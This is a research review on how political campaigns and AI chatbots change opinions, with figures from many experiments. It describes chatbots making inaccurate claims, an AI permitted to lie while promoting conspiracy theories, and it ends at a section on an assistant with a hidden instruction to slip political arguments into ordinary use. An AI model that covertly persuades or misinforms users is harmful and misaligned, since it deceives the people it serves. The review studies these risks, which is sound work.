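Campaigns can change votes in a general election if they start early, but the change does not last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured an early effect and then looked for it again. Three of them also tested similar contact closer to the election. The figures are percentage points of support:

| Contact and race | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
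|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

All four immediate effects are statistically significant, and none of the others is.

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Texas. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the researchers randomize the start date and volume of its television advertising in 18 of the state's 20 media markets. Interviewers phoned a sample of voters every day. A summary by the research centre J-PAL, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, reports that Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in weeks when the advertisements ran, but that the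 effect a week later was −0.17 points. Advertising at full volume would have cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter won over, but the campaign would have lost nearly all of those voters within days. Radio advertisements had no significant effect.

In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) used surveys and records of where advertisements ran to estimate how quickly the effects of campaign advertising fade. The effect halved in about four days in the 2000 presidential election, and in one or two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. A small part of the presidential effect lasted at least six weeks. They suggest that most people judge a candidate by whatever they can remember when asked, and soon forget the advertisement, while a few adjust their overall opinion as they watch and may keep that opinion after forgetting the advertisement.

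Short-lived effects can still decide an election if the advertisements run shortly before the vote. Hill and colleagues found that about half of the advertising effect that survived to election day in 2000 came from the final week. Steady advertising can also sustain an effect that fades. Suppose each day's advertisements move opinion by one unit, and the effect of each day halves every four days. The total levels off at about 6.3 units, when each day's new effect replaces what has faded. If the effect halves every day, the total levels off at 2 units. A campaign that could afford to advertise for years could therefore maintain a change in opinion that would disappear within weeks if the advertisements stopped.

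### Advertisements in surveys and on social media

Even people who are known to have watched a political advertisement change their minds very little. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned each person in a new sample to watch either one or two current political advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. This gave them 59 experimental comparisons.

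On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, about a seventh of the shift that Chen and colleagues' chatbots produced on policy questions. It changed vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers asked these questions immediately after people watched the advertisement, so the figures don't account for any later fading of the effects. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight small errors in the article, none of which changes its conclusions.

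The average effect was small, and the data contain little evidence that any combination of message and audience produced a large one. Advertisements worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and attacks worked about as well as praise. The true effect on vote intention seemed to vary between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so some advertisements may have worked better than others.

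These figures may still be too high for real campaigns. *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2020) points out that such tests remove a message from the "chaotic din of real-world politics".

Field experiments have the opposite weakness, because most test only a single visit or a few advertisements. One pollster compared this to giving people a single potato chip and then checking their health. Two large studies from the 2020 election address this weakness by randomizing exposure to a whole programme of advertising.

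*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, ran the campaign for eight months in five closely contested states and withheld it from a randomly chosen group of voters. The other voters were each shown its advertisements an average of 754 times. Official records showed almost no overall effect on turnout (−0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters a statistical model classed as leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. This 0.7-point difference is just large enough to be statistically significant. The study could not measure whom people voted for, so it does not show whether the campaign changed anyone's choice of candidate.

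Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) used the opposite design in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Working with Meta, they replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other ones for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. After the election, they found no detectable difference in turnout, political knowledge, polarization, donations, opinion of Trump or belief that the election was legitimate. They could rule out an effect on opinion of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

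The estimates of votes gained per dollar are less precise. Among Facebook users, the data rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000 of presidential advertising. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2022) estimates that television wins about 3 votes for the same money. Online advertising could therefore have been several times as cost-effective as television without the experiment detecting it.

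Much of this advertising was not meant to change votes. On Facebook, 46% of the presidential advertisements that users saw asked for donations, and only 26% were meant to persuade. Users also mainly saw advertisements from the party they already supported. In a more direct test of online persuasion, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose the precincts where digital advertisements would run. The advertisements appeared more than a million times, and their effect on the Democratic share of the vote was again small.

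### Unfamiliar candidates and issues

Voters may ignore a general-election campaign because they are loyal to a party, or because they already know most of what it tells them. Under the second explanation, a reasonable person's opinion moves less the more that person already knows. A simple version is:

share of the distance moved = m/(n + m)

Here n is the amount of information the person already has and m is the amount the message adds. A voter with 50 pieces of information about a president who hears one more moves about 2% of the way to the view it supports. A voter with two pieces of information about a judge who hears one more moves a third of the way. If a message only repeats what the voter already knows, m is zero and opinion does not move.

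*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) reports four survey experiments that tested this explanation during the 2020 presidential election, with 113,742 participants and 291 messages. Messages were more persuasive when they contained more information and when they were about a candidate people knew less about. Some people switched to the other party's candidate, which loyalty alone would not predict. The experiments support the idea that information matters, but they do not show that loyalty is unimportant, because a party label is also information, and for many voters it is enough to decide their vote.

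Television advertising follows the same pattern. Sides and colleagues studied more than 4,500 American races from 2000 to 2018. Television markets cross county lines in fairly arbitrary places, so two similar neighbouring counties may see very different numbers of advertisements. The researchers compared such neighbours and, separately, all counties over time. These two methods produced the lower and upper figures below.

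| Office | Gain in vote share from showing 100 more advertisements than the opponent, in points |
|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Senator | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| House member | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 |

In surveys, 15% of people could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 47% for House candidates. Advertising had no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out, so it seems to have worked mainly by changing how people voted.

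In 2016, Working America canvassers in North Carolina spoke to voters about the presidential and Senate races, with no clear effect on either. They then left leaflets about the governor's race and a state Supreme Court race in which the ballot did not list the candidates' parties. Support for the endorsed judge rose by 0.18 SD, or roughly 9 points. The estimate is imprecise, and people may still have had the leaflet at hand when they answered the survey. But because the same visits covered all four races, general fatigue with politics cannot easily explain why only the judge gained.

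### Targeting before AI

If most voters do not respond, a campaign can try to find those who will. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many did not know that the sitting senator often disagreed with them. Todd Rogers and David Nickerson found that the letters corrected this misunderstanding and moved recipients' votes by about 4 points. The method depended on an unusual candidate and a survey that most voters would not answer.

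Working America instead ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see which groups responded, then concentrated on those groups. Scholars Strategy Network's *Kalla and Broockman on What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017) reports that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The later evidence is weaker than the original experiments because it compares changes over time between people canvassers did and did not contact. Targeting also helped the group avoid driving voters away. A leaflet criticising North Carolina's governor over a law on transgender people's use of bathrooms appealed to black voters but put off white voters, so the group stopped visiting many white voters.

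In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing messages to suit each person. They tested advertisements about policy issues on one sample, used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, and tested the predictions on new people. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than two simpler strategies, one of which showed everyone the message that had tested best overall. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they studied. Using more than one personal characteristic to choose the message brought no further gain.

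A 70% improvement is valuable to a campaign, but it only raises a 1-point effect to 1.7 points. The finding also suggests that a detailed personal profile adds little to knowing, say, someone's party or age. Allcott and colleagues found that real campaigns in 2020 showed their Facebook advertisements mostly to existing supporters, and that 90% of the displays of presidential advertisements, narrowly defined, relied on lists or other data from the advertiser. Removing only these targeted advertisements had no reliable effect on any outcome.

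### Repetition

Saturation by repetition means that the tenth showing of an advertisement has less effect than the first. This is plausible, but the campaign evidence for it is thin. If only the early showings worked, an experiment that added one more advertisement would miss the effect, while one that removed them all should find it. Allcott and colleagues removed all political advertisements from some users' Facebook feeds and found no effect. The average Facebook user in their control group was shown 72 different advertisements a total of 132 times over six weeks, so few users saw the same one very often. Effects on opinions and votes were no clearer among people likely to see the most political advertising. However, everyone in the study could still see political advertisements on television, so the result does not rule out saturation from all sources combined.

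Kalla and Broockman considered whether a voter who had already received a hundred leaflets would ignore one more. They doubted that this explained their results, because most voters in their canvassing studies had received no other persuasive visit, even if they had already heard the arguments.

Television advertising shows diminishing returns only at very high volumes. Sides and colleagues found that a candidate's vote share rose roughly in proportion to the candidate's advertising advantage over most of its range, and almost always kept rising slightly at the top. They counted broadcasts, not what each person watched, so the first few ads a person sees could still have the most effect.

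Experiments by Dennis Chong and James Druckman suggest that an argument's strength matters more than how often people hear it. In 2007 they published tests of competing frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that draw attention to one consideration. Adults and students read different mixtures of arguments about limits on urban growth or about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Strong arguments moved opinion, and repeating a weak one did little to help it. This is evidence against the idea that a campaign can win through repetition alone, although reading a few arguments in one sitting is very different from seeing months of advertising.

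### Limited attention

People may also ignore a message because other things compete for their time. In two experiments on Facebook, David Broockman and Donald Green showed candidates' advertisements to randomly chosen users. AcaWiki's *Do Online Advertisements Increase Political Candidates’ Name Recognition or Favorability*, a summary of the research, reports that these users were no more likely to remember the candidate or think well of them. The users probably paid little attention to the advertisements, though they may have noticed them and forgotten.

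Political messages also have trouble reaching the people most worth persuading. Allcott and colleagues found that undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds, and that independents saw the fewest of all. Facebook users who saw no political advertisements interacted slightly more with other political posts, by 0.02 standard deviations, which hints that political advertisements and posts compete for users' attention. But the researchers tested many outcomes, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

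Lack of attention cannot explain all the small effects. In Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments, more than 90% of the people assigned to a campaign advertisement recalled seeing one, yet their opinions barely moved. Working America's canvassers had voters' attention on the doorstep but did not change those voters' choice for president. In Zaller's terms, attention limits how many people receive a campaign's message, but in a presidential race most people who receive it do not accept it.

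### Opposing messages

Two campaigns may each move voters yet leave the result unchanged, because their effects cancel out. This is the form of saturation that the evidence from television best supports. In races for governor, the average county received 1,779 Democratic and 1,788 Republican advertisements in the last two months. By Sides and colleagues' higher estimate, 1,779 unanswered advertisements would move the vote by about 1.5 points, while the average net advantage moved it by almost nothing.

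Opposing candidates' advertising is far from equal in individual places. In races for governor, the standard deviation of the advantage was about 1,200 advertisements, worth 0.7 to 1 point by the same estimates. Some candidates therefore gained from outspending their opponents, and the national average is nearly equal partly because Democrats advertised more in some places and Republicans in others.

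Cancellation between opposing campaigns cannot explain why a randomized experiment finds no effect. If one campaign visits a random group of voters and not the rest, its opponent does not know which voters are in which group, so it reaches both equally. Comparing the groups should therefore still show the effect of the visits. Kalla and Broockman conclude that late contact in general elections has no average effect for the other side to cancel.

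Opposing messages can also weaken each other, which would appear in experiments as a small effect. A voter who has just heard about a candidate's tax plan from one side and his record on crime from the other has both in mind, so a canvasser who brings up taxes again changes nothing. Chong and Druckman found that opposing arguments of similar strength largely offset each other, and that a strong argument prevailed over a weak one. Competition therefore reduced the influence of framing but did not remove it.

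Chong and Druckman found in a 2010 study that this result depended on timing. When they separated the opposing messages by days or weeks, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message were more likely to keep the opinion it gave them. Opposing campaigns thus offset each other best when voters hear them close together. A side that stops campaigning for a few weeks leaves the other unopposed during that time, even if both send the same number of messages overall.

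The effect of competition between campaigns is hard to isolate in elections. As election day approaches, voters hear more from both sides, see the same advertisements more often, learn more from the news and settle on a candidate. Any of these could explain why the table shows smaller effects for late contact than for early contact. Famous candidates also attract heavy advertising from both sides, while races for offices such as state treasurer attract little, so the larger effects in those races could arise because voters know little about the candidates, because they hear few competing messages, or both. Many primaries are fiercely competitive, yet campaigns still change votes in them, which suggests that party labels and existing knowledge limit persuasion more than competition alone does.

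Survey experiments only weakly support the idea of saturation. If saturation occurs, a new advertisement should have less effect on people in closely contested states, who see far more campaign advertising than others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that advertisements changed people's opinion of a candidate by almost the same amount in contested states as elsewhere. The effect on intended vote was 1.7 points smaller in contested states, but that estimate has a standard error of 1 point. The same advertisement also did not clearly lose its effect when the researchers tested it again later in the campaign.

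### What cheaper messages can and cannot change

The main cost of most political advertising is showing it to people. Allcott and colleagues put the price of a thousand displays on Facebook at $25.10, regardless of how long the advertisement took to make. When they removed a political advertisement, Facebook replaced it with another advertisement, so the total number shown stayed the same. If AI lets ten times as many groups produce advertisements, the price of reaching someone may therefore rise.

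Chatbots also face the limit that human canvassers met in 2016. Being able to produce many versions of an argument does not give a chatbot more new facts about a well-known candidate. It could still help by finding a relevant fact that a particular voter has missed, as the abortion-rights group did in Oregon. But no one has established how the effect of AI persuasion grows as people encounter more of it in ordinary life.

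Lower costs can do more to offset the decay of persuasive effects. Perry's campaign could not have spent $3 million a week for years to keep a 5-point gain, but a government or movement that could hold people's attention almost for free might sustain one. Hill and colleagues list wartime propaganda among the cases where constant communication can make short-lived effects last. Opponents with the same technology could respond just as constantly, so the gain would depend on one side having better access to the audience or starting much sooner.

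Cheap messages could also reach voters in races that now get little advertising. In the last two months of races for state treasurer, each party aired fewer than 100 advertisements in the average county, compared with more than 1,000 in presidential races. An advantage of 300 advertisements would gain a candidate about 1 point in a treasurer's race but less than a tenth of a point in a presidential race.

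## Persuasive conversations with AI: controlled experiments

American campaigns rarely change votes shortly before a general election, yet a few minutes with a chatbot can move people's stated opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from survey experiments with the same basic design. Participants recruited online rate how far they agree with a statement, usually about a policy. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to a text conversation with a language model that has instructions to argue for one side, or to a control group, which typically chats with an AI about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the groups:

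effect = average final rating after a persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group

Adjusting for each person's initial rating makes the estimate more precise. The control group is necessary because people's ratings change even when nobody tries to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), believers in conspiracy theories who chatted about unrelated topics, such as cats and dogs, still lowered their belief by an average of 1.4 points out of 100.

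Many of these studies report effects in "percentage points", but "scale points" would be clearer because the unit is a point on an agreement scale from 0 to 100. A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that a tenth of people moved by 100, so it does not show that 10% of people changed sides.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, puts the number of individuals at more than 42,000. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A typical version of the chatbot moved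 opinion by 9.4 scale points, and by 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with it.

Much of this effect does not depend on conversation. Reading a 200-word argument written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved participants by 6.1 scale points, and talking to the same model instead moved them by 2.9 points more. The short text therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversation, and the proportion was almost the same for GPT-4.5, a larger model.

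Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In August 2025 they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. On immigration, the case was for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges, and participants either talked to a chatbot, watched a human advocate in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, or watched an unrelated video. On the minimum wage, chatbots argued against raising it to $15 an hour. The figures show how much each treatment raised the share of people who agreed with it, in percentage points:

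| | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Human advocate's video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The standard errors for the chatbots are a little over one point, so the gaps between neighbouring models may be due to chance, but every model did better than the video. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker than the other because a technical fault left that video blank. The researchers instead took its effect from their 2025 study and adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Chatbots also had more time to make their case. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video.

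A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people. Each chatbot argued against the participant's view. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The video changed views on immigration by many times the 0.7 points by which presidential advertisements changed vote intention in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments. People in a survey seem to change their views on a college-fees policy much more readily than their choice of president, whoever is persuading them. Part of the difference between the effects of chatbots and election campaigns therefore comes from the subject.

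Before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Hause Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale of preference, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less than 2 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. The smaller American effects fit the results of the campaign experiments, in which well-known candidates and party loyalty limited persuasion.

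Even so, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects as several times those of typical political advertisements. Chen and colleagues note that this comparison is indirect, because the advertising figures come from earlier experiments with different participants.

### Model size, training and instructions

If bigger models were much more persuasive, whoever could afford them would have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing used in its initial training, and found that ten times as much computing increased persuasion by about 1.6 scale points. The relationship was clear among models the researchers had prepared for conversation in the same way. They found no reliable relationship among commercial models, which companies refine by different and mostly secret methods.

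Post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, can affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 scale points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that a company would gain less from using a hundred times as much computing.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier experiment made no clear difference. It worked better to have the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a separate model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted would change the person's mind most. This selection added 2.3 scale points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models, but only 0.6 to the 9.8-point effect of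 commercial models. With it, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a company that might refuse to help.

The chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 scale points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two techniques borrowed from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

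The advantage of the information instruction does not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues used the same wording in their August 2025 experiment and found no overall gain. The instruction slightly helped Claude, Gemini and Grok, but reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A campaign would have to retest its instructions whenever it changed models.

Personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 scale points, and no method added more than 1 point. This agrees with the earlier finding that targeting advertisements by many personal details works little better than targeting them by one. Every chatbot in the study could respond to whatever the participant typed, so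 the result is weak evidence about the value of answering people's objections.

When the researchers combined the best model, training, instructions and personal data, they estimated an effect of 15.9 scale points, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

### AI against expert humans

Experiments with crowd workers cannot show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* therefore tested AI against people with a record of success, who were given time to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text with a human or an AI, without being told which.

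Some of the human persuaders were ordinary people picked at random, and others were the top performers in a tournament among 1,154 people. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues for everyone and did about eight hours of paid research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

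| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in scale points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The row for coached debaters compares them with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average across three experiments. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group the human belonged to.

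Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They argued with the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 scale point, which could be due to chance.

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 scale points to zero (95% range −1.7 to 1.6).

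Sentence for sentence, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, but it was more persuasive overall because it wrote more in the same conversation. The result may not hold in other settings. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, far slower than ordinary speech, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A campaign worker with prepared answers might do better by text, and a canvasser on a doorstep can talk much faster than people type. The experiment also paired strangers, so it did not test whether an AI would be more persuasive than a friend, doctor or priest.

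### The role of information

A longer message could persuade because it contains more evidence or because it looks impressive. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by counting checkable factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 scale points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the chatbot versions they tested.

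In the comparison with experts, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Participants who talked to the slower version rated its arguments much weaker and said they had learned much less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted the effect on opinion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans.

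These are mostly correlations, and slowing the AI also reduced how much it wrote and how many claims it made. A stronger test is to stop the AI from using facts. Costello and colleagues did this with people who believed a conspiracy theory, which each participant described in their own words. A chatbot that countered the theory with evidence and reasoning reduced belief by 10.9 scale points. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used more stories and appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A chatbot told to inform people, with no instruction to persuade them, was about as effective as the original.

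More claims do not always help, though. Costello and colleagues also told the chatbot to be brief, which halved the length of its replies and cut its claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, with no detectable loss of persuasion. However, their experiment could only have detected a loss of more than half the effect. The coached debaters' results also hint that fewer claims can be enough. They matched the slowed AI with about five claims per conversation, estimated from the study's figures for how much coaching increased the number, compared with the AI's twelve. The simplest explanation is that a large effect requires relevant facts, that the first few matter most, and that skilled humans partly make up for having fewer.

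This also fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that campaign messages were more persuasive when they contained more information. An AI with information about almost every policy can nearly always find a fact the other person has not heard.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Factual claims can persuade people whether or not they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The August 2024 version was less persuasive and more accurate.

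In the combination the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is about seven false or misleading claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical condition.

The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but persuaded no better. Training models to imitate successful conversations improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points without making them less persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims, one that developers could reduce.

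Audiences are unlikely to recognize and discount false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes in opinion. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so the choice of model affects how well informed people are afterwards.

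Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries studied, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the political right.

### Correcting and spreading false beliefs

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, a kind of belief many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, with 903 believers and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 scale points after a conversation about the theory. About 23% of those who had thought their theory more likely true than false came to think it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

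The effect was still large among people who said the belief was important to them, and among those whose friends and family mostly shared it. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with low trust moved by about 11 points. A single message written for the individual had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The researchers suggest that humans might do about as well if they had the same evidence, though few people know enough to answer any theory a stranger brings up.

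Chatbots can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The researchers allowed the AI to lie. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and was not consistently better at lowering belief than at raising it. Participants rated the AI as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory.

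Some of the results were more reassuring. Conversations arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than conversations arguing for one. They also strongly affected the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while conversations in favour had little effect. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

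This can be reconciled with the finding that made-up information did not help a model argue about policy. There are usually real facts on both sides of a policy dispute, so a chatbot can make a full case without inventing any, which it cannot do for most conspiracy theories. A rule of accuracy therefore protects people from false stories much better than from one-sided political arguments, and only when the model's owner applies it.

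### From opinions to action

In an experiment described earlier, talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also reports a second experiment, with new participants and a new set of persuasion strategies, in which the increase was 19.7 points. The eight petitions dealt with causes such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

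The lack of correlation between effects on opinion and on signing, mentioned earlier, is based on so few comparisons that the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

In the second experiment, providing information about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, but it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies worked best, raising it by 23.7 points. The strategies differed much less in their effect on signing than on opinion, so a campaign seeking signatures probably gains more from getting people to talk to the AI than from choosing the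 right strategy.

Further analysis suggests a reason for the mismatch between opinion and action. Chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who already had. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, studies that measure only opinion miss the mobilisation of existing supporters. This may matter more for unrest than persuasion does, since the Russian network VK seems to have increased protest by helping people who were already discontented to organise.

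However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. The other actions in these experiments were also small, such as giving away part of a bonus. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could donate any part of £1 to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21p compared with the control group. Professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years fundraising for the charity, raised them by about 7p.

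That AI had instructions to raise money, and a chatbot that only gives advice may have no such effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants found the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human, but donations were the same in all three groups.

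### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after one month, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, the conversations about Save the Children no longer had a detectable effect on donations.

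The researchers found that 14% of the effect was left after five months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left only about 1%. The studies used different models and issues, but the figures suggest that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern for presidential advertising, although its effects faded within days. Corrections of false beliefs may last longer. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the fall in conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months.

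Lasting effects are also evidence against a common objection to survey experiments, that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone doing that would have little reason to give the same answer ten months later.

### Paid attention and absent opponents

In these experiments, usually only one side has an advocate. Participants can object, but they are less prepared than the chatbot, and nobody points out what it has left out. In real politics, arguments attract replies, and Chong and Druckman found that opposing arguments of similar strength largely cancelled out when people heard them together. Two equally good chatbots might also cancel each other out. The closest evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, where later corrections reversed the increase in belief. But the researchers made sure that participants received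 the correction, and outside an experiment, people who hear a false story may not hear the reply.

Participants are also paid to take part. Those in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, but they averaged seven, so people seem willing to continue once they have started. According to LSE, the researchers acknowledge that long conversations full of information may be the hardest thing to obtain in the real world. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, arguments slipped into everyday chatbot use moved opinion only about a tenth as much as one conversation devoted to arguing the case.

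A chatbot can therefore have a large effect on the people who talk to it but barely change a country's average opinion. If one voter in 50 agrees to talk to a campaign's chatbot and each moves by 10 scale points, the average opinion of all voters moves by 0.2 points, and most of that change will have faded a few months later.

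## AI persuasion in ordinary use and in elections

Most conversations with chatbots are about work, homework or everyday problems, so anyone trying to persuade a popular assistant's users would have to slip the argument into those conversations or wait for people to bring up politics. The political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested the first approach in a field experiment in the summer of 2026, which they describe in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

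### An assistant with a hidden instruction

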